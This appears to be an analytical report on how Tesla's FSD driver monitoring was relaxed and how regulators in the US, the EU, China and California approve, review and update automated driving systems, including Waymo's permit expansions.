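Tesla's older system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane. It is mainly useful on highways, though drivers could also switch it on elsewhere. Full Self-Driving (FSD) brought automated driving to city streets, first as a test version called FSD Beta. *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* (Hetzner, 2021) reports a plan to widen access while a federal investigation of Tesla was already open.

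By April 2026 FSD could start from a parked position, follow a route, make turns, and park at the destination. Tesla's notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026), describe it as able to drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and add that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous". Autopilot requires hands on the steering wheel, but by December 2025 FSD did not (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, 2025).

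Tesla also made it easier to start a trip with FSD. After tapping the on-screen button, drivers had to press and release the brake to confirm. This confirmation worked much like a permission prompt, except that it covered the whole trip. In Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*, Tesla announced that it was now off by default, though drivers can turn it back on.

### How Tesla relaxed driver monitoring

Driver monitoring uses cameras and sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla's early systems relied on a reminder to keep hands on the wheel, which drivers called the "nag". In 2023 Tesla planned to let experienced FSD Beta users switch the reminder off. The OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the plan as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so.

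In spring 2025, owners of cars with Tesla's newer computer noticed that FSD v13.2.9 let them glance away from the road more. Tesla hadn't mentioned this in the release notes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for Autopilot software, confirmed the change in a reply on X and called it "much needed".

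Musk had already explained the reasoning on an earnings call. Drivers were switching FSD off to change something on the screen and then back on, which Musk considered less safe than letting them look away briefly. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating short glances, but Musk also said that strict monitoring made the subscription less valuable. Musk looked forward to owners being able to do whatever they wanted, "including sleep", and said that Tesla would relax the monitoring a little "every few weeks or every month".

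That November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, essentially allow people to text and drive. On 4 December a user on X asked whether FSD v14.2.1 allowed texting. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg noted that texting while driving was illegal in every state except Montana. Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* (2025) described a trial in which the car allowed phone use in light traffic and warned the driver when traffic was dense.

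In April and May 2026, Tesla listed improved monitoring "sensitivity" as an upcoming change, with better tracking of the driver's eyes. In June it listed the improvement as delivered, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*. Drivers already had it by then, according to *Issue 412* of Tesletter, a newsletter for owners. The word "sensitivity" doesn't make clear whether the car will warn a distracted driver earlier or later than before.

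A tester for Teslarati found that how soon the car warned a distracted driver depended on the speed profile, the setting for how assertively the car drives. In Mad Max, the fastest profile, ordinary use of the touchscreen could trigger a warning. In Hurry, a warning came after about 31 seconds of using the screen. In Standard, the tester scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning. These results come from one enthusiast's drives, not a controlled test. TeslaMagz also mentions an additional attention alert in the same spring notes, so Tesla was not loosening every check.

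### Still Level 2

None of these updates changed FSD's legal level, because the driver still had a duty to supervise constantly. Tesla had changed only how long a driver could neglect that duty before the car issued a warning. In practice, the driver may be closer to the "observer" on Feng and colleagues' scale, stepping in only in an emergency.

At 65 miles per hour, a car covers more than 1.4 miles in 80 seconds. When NHTSA studied frontal crashes involving Autopilot, it could determine how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of them. In 90 of those, the time was under ten seconds. A driver could look down at a phone, miss all the time when braking would have helped, and still be well within the time the car allowed in the Teslarati trial.

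*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos of owners sleeping, working on a laptop, and playing a video game, one of whom had "beat the eye tracking camera". Such videos can't show how common this is, and drivers defeating a safeguard is a different problem from Tesla relaxing one. But reliance can become widespread without anyone defeating a safeguard. In August, TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reported on owners who hardly drove themselves any more but were still legally responsible for the car.

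Better software may make supervision harder. Tesla said that FSD v15, which it began releasing on 21 November 2026, cut the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, notes that Tesla published neither the underlying rate nor the data, and cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of roughly 50,000 miles between such interventions. If that is right, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would have to prevent a serious error about once every four years. Few people would stay alert for that long, yet a million such drivers would together have to prevent about 250,000 serious errors a year.

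The people who could gain the most from FSD may also find it hardest to supervise. In July Tesla advertised it with the story of a 93-year-old customer who could now visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) adds that the driver must be ready to take over at any time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out this tension. FSD could still make such a driver safer than she would be without it, but she remains responsible for taking over, which needs quick reactions.

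The relaxation of driver monitoring was a poor authorization point. Tesla decided on it, and Musk openly described the direction and the eventual goal. But Tesla left at least one step out of its release notes and described another in terms few owners could understand. Owners can choose not to use a phone while FSD is driving, but pedestrians and people in other cars have no say in how long Tesla lets drivers look away from the road.

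### What NHTSA did after the crashes

NHTSA's main investigation of Autopilot began with Teslas that had struck emergency vehicles. The regulator eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which early reports suggested that Autopilot was in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. In another 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

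In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time, which shows that a driver can pass the car's attention check without paying attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with software that let the driver do so little. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver isn't in control.

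After a series of meetings with the regulator, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. The recall update added larger warnings, closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts, stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, so that drivers who accidentally overrode the steering would notice that the car had stopped steering. By January 2026, 98.8% of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

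NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in vehicles that already had the update. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners of recalled cars had to turn on the simpler activation method themselves, and the engineers were able to turn it off while driving.

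In its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that followed activation, and asked Tesla to explain the change. A company can therefore adjust a safety measure after agreeing to it in a recall, using the same kind of update that delivered it. NHTSA excluded FSD from the system under inquiry, so the inquiry does not cover the later relaxations of FSD's monitoring.

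Two other investigations do concern FSD. The one on poor visibility covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late. In March 2026 NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. Tesla estimated that its update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations, mostly running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. It is examining whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to supervise it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla buys time on FSD probe*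 reported that Tesla then had 8,313 potential violations to review. Tesla said its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant items, so this number is a better measure of the workload than of the danger. In March NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to finish one of its answers.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Crashes cited | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | 2021 | 2,031,220 recalled | 956 reviewed | Closed in April 2024 after the recall |
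| Whether the recall worked | April 2024 | 2,031,220 | 20 | Apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2,410,002, later about 3.2 million | 9 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 14 | Apparently still at the preliminary stage |

Neither FSD investigation directly addresses whether Tesla should have relaxed the monitoring. But NHTSA asked Tesla how the software had classified the driver's attention in each crash linked to a traffic violation, so the agency may still learn something about this.

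NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system at Level 2 or above was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. Companies don't have to report how many miles their systems drive, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from these reports. Tesla also regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described what investigators had found in the redacted filings. The fact that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and the redactions make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA to find out whether it did.

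### How the robotaxis lost their safety monitors

When Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode along as a safety monitor. The monitor sat in the passenger seat in Texas, while local regulations in California required a person in the driver's seat, according to Notebookcheck. Later that year, Tesla removed the monitor from some Model Y cars and tested them in Austin with nobody inside. By then it had reported seven crashes of its supervised Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, none apparently causing serious injury, according to EVDANCE's *Tesla begins unsupervised robotaxi tests in Austin*, a post on a vendor's blog. The Cybercab service, which began in September 2026, uses cars with no steering wheel or pedals for a monitor to use.

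Federal law didn't require NHTSA to approve the removal of the monitors, so Tesla itself chose the date and decided what evidence was sufficient. Removing a monitor is a recognisable decision to hand over more control, and outsiders can see the empty seat, but they can't see a change in how many seconds a private driver may look at a phone.

Oversight again came afterwards, prompted by a member of the public who sent NHTSA three videos in September 2026 and alleged that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegation merits a full investigation.

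Tesla still doesn't allow private owners to stop watching the road. Tesla North's *Tesla Aims for Q4 Unsupervised FSD Release to Customers* (2026) reported that in April Musk guessed that permission would come in the fourth quarter of 2026, area by area, once Tesla had checked for unusual hazards such as complex intersections. Lambert reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) that by October the expected date had moved to 2027. If Tesla keeps to the plan, each area would have its own authorization point, and Tesla would again judge the evidence.

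### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla argues that FSD prevents crashes. The company has claimed that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver, and that the technology could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Tesla's chief financial officer has called FSD ten times safer. Tesla also presented its statistics to regulators in Europe.

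Independent traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the statistics amount to misleading marketing. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* explains that the 32,000 figure assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each one is at least seven times safer. Reuters also found that Tesla counted only airbag-deployment crashes for its own cars, but compared them with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. The average American vehicle is also far older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features unrelated to FSD.

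Counting different types of crashes can greatly distort a safety comparison. In 2021 data that NHTSA reviewed, airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If one group counted only those crashes and another counted every police-reported crash, the first would look 5.6 times safer even if both drove equally well. The distortion in Tesla's figures is probably smaller, because its national comparison uses crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal described that comparison in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

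The senators also objected that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from FSD six seconds before a collision would count as having crashed without it. Tesla may also miss severe crashes that destroy the car's ability to send data. NHTSA had found the same weakness in Tesla's Autopilot figures.

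Given these objections, Tesla's published numbers can't establish whether FSD is safer than ordinary driving, or by how much, though the objections don't show that it is more dangerous. A fair test would compare FSD with other new cars on similar roads, using the same definition of a crash. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles its cars drive with FSD on and off, data that would help with this comparison. A spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for verification.

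Even a fair comparison would measure the safety of FSD with a driver supervising it. If the drivers in the data were watching the road because the car required it, their crash rate can't justify letting them text. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued to Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role changes. To support relaxing the requirement again, Tesla would need to show what happened to crashes after it last did so.

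## The same Tesla software before European and Chinese regulators

In the European Union, Tesla could not send FSD to customers' cars until a regulator had approved it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026, for the Netherlands only. By early December twelve countries allowed the system, and a vote on EU-wide approval was planned for 15 December. The European and American systems are similar, and both are driver assistance. But according to RDW, European cars run different software versions with different functions, so the two are not directly comparable.

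### Type approval and its exemption for new technology

Under type approval, a regulator must approve a vehicle or system before a company may sell it or switch it on. RDW issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for complete vehicles and components.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* explains that the current rules allow hands-free systems only on highways. FSD also drives in cities, so it did not fit the ordinary procedure, and Tesla applied under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, an exemption for technology that the rules do not yet cover. To qualify, a maker must show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways.

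The exemption starts in one country, whose authority grants a provisional approval valid only there. Other countries may recognise it one at a time. The authority also asks the European Commission to authorise the system for the whole EU, and the member states vote on this in a technical committee. Authorisation requires the support of 55% of the states (15 of the 27), representing 65% of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse six months later, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

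A yes vote would also affect other carmakers. Under Article 40 of the same regulation, the Commission must then take steps to adapt the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that this turns a vote on one product into a major policy decision, made by the committee behind closed doors.

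### What the Dutch regulator approved, and what it kept secret

RDW examined the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. In the approved version, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check their eyes and hands. The car warns drivers who stop paying attention, and if they persist, it temporarily locks them out of the system. RDW wrote that reading a newspaper at the wheel is neither permitted nor possible, and that "continuous strict monitoring" makes FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe".

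The regulator published no evidence for either claim. It told Reuters that releasing details of its tests would expose Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been asking for confidentiality since late 2024, and in April 2025 an employee wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document. RDW denies withholding anything at Tesla's request and says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six other countries also refused to release test data.

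RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told the public, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped to write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason for the secrecy. A company may have a fair claim to protect its source code, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how many kilometres RDW drove or how often its testers had to intervene.

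Some indirect evidence suggests that the file is better than Tesla's advertising. Norway's road authority saw the Dutch data and said they differed from the statistics on Tesla's website and showed a smaller safety advantage. RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics. In June the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval over those statistics, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

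### How Tesla pressed for a lighter review

In October 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. Claims Journal reprinted it as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The emails with the Dutch regulator, RDW, matter most because the other countries rely heavily on its work.

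*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes the main exchanges. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. The following April, RDW invoiced Tesla €365,000 for five months of work, since carmakers pay for these reviews in Europe. Tesla called the cost extremely high and said it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account of every RDW employee's work on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator might reduce the effort required.

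Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough and that no inspector needed to travel to watch the tests. RDW offered to observe part of the testing remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the regulator did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question Tesla's update process.

Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW answered that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and that contact with them is routine. Such contact is indeed routine, and a company may reasonably query a bill. Remote observation may be adequate for some tests. But Lambert reports that RDW offered to do less soon after Tesla had withheld payment, and without the test file outsiders cannot tell whether RDW left out anything important.

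### What other countries questioned

Four days after the Dutch approval, Tesla approached Swedish officials, who had not yet seen any documentation. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* describes what northern European regulators wrote to one another. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the car exceed speed limits. Jukka Juhola, a Finnish official, asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Others wondered how the car would handle a moose, whether drivers could get around the features meant to stop them from using phones, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

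Some of the same regulators were impressed. A Danish official wrote that the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one praised their handling of the traffic around the Arc de Triomphe. Finland's transport agency later said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted that drivers could take over safely after the system made a sudden mistake.

Musk had urged customers to press regulators for approval, and many wrote to them. Tesla's policy manager apologised to a Norwegian official and called such emails "usually not helpful for the approval process".

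The objections mattered because Tesla needed these countries' votes. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met the company in September. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on a limit for speeding and that Tesla offered to change the software's name. Germany would then support approval in Brussels. France, which had said it would not approve FSD in its existing form, began its own tests.

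| Concern | Raised by | Reported change in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Sweden, France, Germany and others | Maximum excess over the limit cut from 50% to 10%; setting returns to zero at each start |
| Driver attention | France and others | Earlier warnings; hands on the wheel above 130 km/h |
| Phone use | Several regulators, in emails | Only the general tightening of monitoring |
| Icy roads | Finland | None |
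| Name | Sweden, Germany | Tesla Assisted Driving |

On a street with a 30 km/h limit, the old maximum allowed the car to drive at 45 km/h, while the new one allows 33. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 45 km/h has almost 1.9 times as much as it has at 33.

RDW had approved the 50% setting after its long review. The officials who objected to it relied largely on the documents and demonstrations they received. The review worked better here because a second group of regulators could reject the setting. The new cap also works only if the car detects the speed limit correctly. Belgian testers reported in September that it often misread limits, and *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) cites measurements from Brussels in which a Tesla exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road.

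The new name corrects a misleading impression, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that little else had changed on Tesla's German website. Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

### The vote planned for 15 December

*Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) lists the countries besides the Netherlands that allow the system: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, despite its earlier questions about ice. Two committee meetings had ended without a vote, and the Commission postponed a third from 1 to 15 December.

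On 4 December the French transport minister announced that France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. If Germany and all twelve countries that already allow the system also vote yes, Tesla will have the support of fourteen states with roughly 62% of the EU's population. Adding Spain or Poland would then meet both the state and population requirements, but adding a country as small as Ireland would meet only the first.

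The outcome was still open in early December. A country that recognised the Dutch approval does not have to vote for it. Jakobi reports that the Commission and the other parties still considered technical changes necessary. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on 15 December as possible but not certain.

### What must a regulator approve again after an update?

Prior approval would do little to control autonomy if a carmaker could freely change the system afterward. Two regulations cover such changes. UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have an approved process for managing software updates. For each update, the company must assess and record whether the new software affects anything a regulator has approved, or adds or alters functions. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, it must also tell the authority that granted the approval about any change to the details in the approval file.

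The authority then decides how much to re-examine. If the system clearly still complies, the authority can revise the file without repeating any tests. If it needs more tests, or if the approval certificate itself has to change, it issues an extension. A large enough change requires a new approval, while an update to the music player requires none of these steps.

RDW reviewed Tesla's autumn changes before they reached customers. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved them on 3 November at Tesla's request. The regulator concluded that they would not harm the car's driving or have unintended effects. According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW judged that the existing approval still applied, did not amend the approval document, and informed nine other countries that had accepted its approval. This was sensible because the changes mostly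 made the system stricter.

Suppose Tesla wrote a European update that made the car wait ten seconds instead of five before warning a driver who looked away. (These numbers are invented.) UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's attention and escalate its warnings, so Tesla could not reasonably treat the update as irrelevant to the approval. It would have to notify RDW and wait.

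RDW would compare the new timing with Regulation 171 and the terms of the exemption. If the regulation did not allow ten seconds, Tesla would have to show again that the system was as safe as the rules require. Even if it did, RDW would have good reason to repeat its tests, because it had attributed the system's safety to strict monitoring. In the United States, Tesla had made such a change without asking anyone.

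The European procedure therefore contains an authorization point for this update, but it has two weaknesses. First, Tesla makes the initial judgment about whether an update affects the approval, and RDW can check that judgment only if it understands how Tesla makes it. The RDW employee preferred not to explore that subject in depth. Second, the approval file is secret. If it records a specific warning time, Tesla has to report a change to that time, but if it describes monitoring only in general terms, Tesla could argue that the update changes nothing in the file.

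A retrained driving model would be harder to classify than a change to a warning time. It might behave slightly differently at every junction, mostly for the better, without adding a function or changing a setting. RDW could not repeat eighteen months of testing for each version, but it could keep a fixed set of difficult situations, run every new model through them, and require a fuller review if the results got worse or if drivers had to intervene in new kinds of places.

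Other countries have less control over updates than over the original approval. In November RDW informed the nine countries of its conclusion. A government that had accepted the system because of its strict monitoring might learn in the same way that RDW had allowed looser monitoring. The Commission could prevent this by writing the maximum warning time into its authorisation, so that RDW could not relax that limit alone.

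After release, RDW receives monthly reports. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that, according to RDW, no incident since April had required it to intervene. This is somewhat reassuring, but RDW is judging the performance of a system it approved itself. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates crashes.

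### China's suspension and the December upgrade

Tesla released a less advanced version of FSD in China in February 2025. The rollout was soon put on hold pending regulatory approval, and for most of the next two years Chinese owners could use Tesla's assisted driving only on highways, where it changed lanes and took exits. Many had paid about $8,000 for the package.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade in China that also handles intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver supervising. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) reports that eligible cars would get it in batches within two to six weeks, and that cars built before 2023 do not qualify. Tesla had already renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving on regulators' instructions. It is unclear how much regulators approved, since Musk had said a day earlier that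 Tesla would probably get approval for Full Self-Driving in China that month, and Reuters could not immediately identify which version the cars were receiving.

China suspended a release that had already begun. European type approval is meant to make such suspensions unnecessary. BYD and car brands backed by Huawei were expanding similar city driving features in China while Tesla waited. It is difficult to say how much of Tesla's delay was about safety without knowing what the regulators asked of each company.

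### What the delay cost and what the reviews found

Tesla argues that more people will die if regulators wait. Its best evidence from Europe is collision data for April to August 2026, covering more than 100 million km of driving in five countries. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self driving safety data ahead EU vote* reports 12 collisions for cars using FSD and 627 for cars driven manually.

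These totals mean little without the distance driven in each mode. If FSD covered more than about 2% of the combined distance, it had fewer collisions per kilometre. If it covered 10%, and manual driving on the same trips would have been as dangerous as manual driving in general, FSD prevented about 58 collisions in those months. In that case, a longer review would have meant losing a real benefit. But drivers choose when to use FSD and may take over when a situation looks difficult, which would make the software look safer than it is. The totals also don't show how serious the collisions were.

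The delay also had a commercial cost. Tesla has called approval important for reviving its European sales, which fell 27% in 2025. In China, its sales fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, three times the overall decline in electric car sales, though competition and price probably contributed.

In return, European drivers got a lower limit on speeding, earlier warnings and a more accurate name. Tesla could have made all three changes before it applied, and it agreed to the speeding limit and the name within weeks once Germany made its support depend on them. The changes' safety benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and they account for only a small part of the delay. The Dutch tests took up most of it, at eighteen months. While RDW keeps the results secret, the public cannot judge whether the tests found dangerous faults or could safely have been shorter.

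## Driverless car permits in California and Texas

In California, a company needs permission before it runs a car that nobody supervises, and again before it runs that car in a new area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether such cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter transport as well as utilities, decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

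### The stages and who decides

The DMV completed its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company has to test with a driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The table gives the requirements for cars, and heavy trucks need ten times as many test miles.

| Permission | Decided by | What the company must show | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trials under controlled conditions, trained drivers, $5 million in insurance or equivalent, a safety case | Test driver at the wheel; no fares; renewal every two years |
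| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles with a test driver; records of failures, collisions and hard braking; a plan for police and firefighters | Approved conditions only; no fares; renewal every two years |
| Commercial deployment | DMV | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver; a safety case | Approved conditions only; no expiry date |
| Carrying passengers | CPUC | The matching DMV permit, insurance and, for driverless cars, a passenger safety plan | Separate permits for free and paid rides, with and without a driver |

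A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is approved to drive in, including area, types of road, speed, weather and hours. In 2024, for example, the California DMV listed Nuro's cars as allowed to drive at any time of day, but only in two counties, in fair weather and at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the maker to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their approved domain.

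A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV considerable discretion.

The safety case matters more than the mileage. An ordinary driver covers the required 50,000 miles in about four years, and driving that far can expose frequent faults. But Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so 50,000 miles is too few to show whether a car is less likely than a person to kill someone.

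### Which changes need a new application

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it changes the automation level or its operating days or hours, enters a new area, adds a type of road or a vehicle model, or drops a restriction such as not driving in fog. It must also apply before raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, and the company must wait for approval before making the change.

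The speed rule measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit, so a company can't avoid review by adding ten miles per hour twice. Few other systems that hand over authority in small steps have a fixed baseline like this. Still, a car approved for 35 miles per hour could apparently go up to 50 without a new application.

New driving software is not on the list unless it brings one of the listed changes, so a company could replace the model that drives its whole fleet without asking the DMV. A European carmaker, by contrast, must assess whether an update affects its approval. Requiring approval for every release would delay repairs, which is a good reason not to require it, and California requires companies to issue updates when they are needed for safety. If a company deploys a function it didn't disclose in its application, the DMV can suspend its permit immediately.

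Fleet size isn't on the list either, so a company can put ten times as many cars on the road without a new application.

### How Waymo moved up, and how closely regulators looked

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone through every stage. It began as Google's self-driving project, which received a permit to test with drivers in September 2014. In October 2018 Waymo became the first company allowed to test in California without drivers. According to Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), the permit covered Mountain View and the surrounding towns, at any hour, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour.

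In February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Waymo to charge for rides with a safety driver aboard, which until then had to be free (CPUC, 2022). That November, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, the commission approved free rides without a driver. Waymo then applied to charge for those too, and it has since filed three requests to extend the paid service.

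| What Waymo asked the CPUC to allow | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
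| Much more of the state, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners voted on the first request, and staff decided the later three. Opponents appealed the 2024 decision, but the commissioners upheld it that June. Waymo could use the new permission during the appeal. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) explains that staff may decide such requests because they need only determine "as a technical matter" whether the commission has already authorized what the company wants.

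For an extension, CPUC staff check the passenger safety plan but don't reassess the driving. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, reach a person for help and deal with someone hostile. In 2025, staff received 23 letters of support for the San José extension and no protests.

The 2026 request met more resistance. San Diego's transit agency feared that stalled Waymo cars would block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came to their communities. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected both arguments as outside the scope of the review, writing that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the commission had already decided against giving cities a veto. The review was still more than a formality, because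 staff had asked Waymo for more information about keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars and protecting riders during major disruptions.

If anyone closely examined the driving in these new areas, it was therefore the DMV. The CPUC's letters record the dates of the DMV's approvals but not the evidence behind them. The DMV gave all the approvals in the table before it adopted the current rules, so the new mileage and safety-case requirements for extensions did not apply.

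Waymo's last request covered 18 counties, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). Waymo will open in San Diego first, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). The company must file for each expansion, but it decides how large an expansion to request. It can now enter each approved county when it chooses, without asking either agency again.

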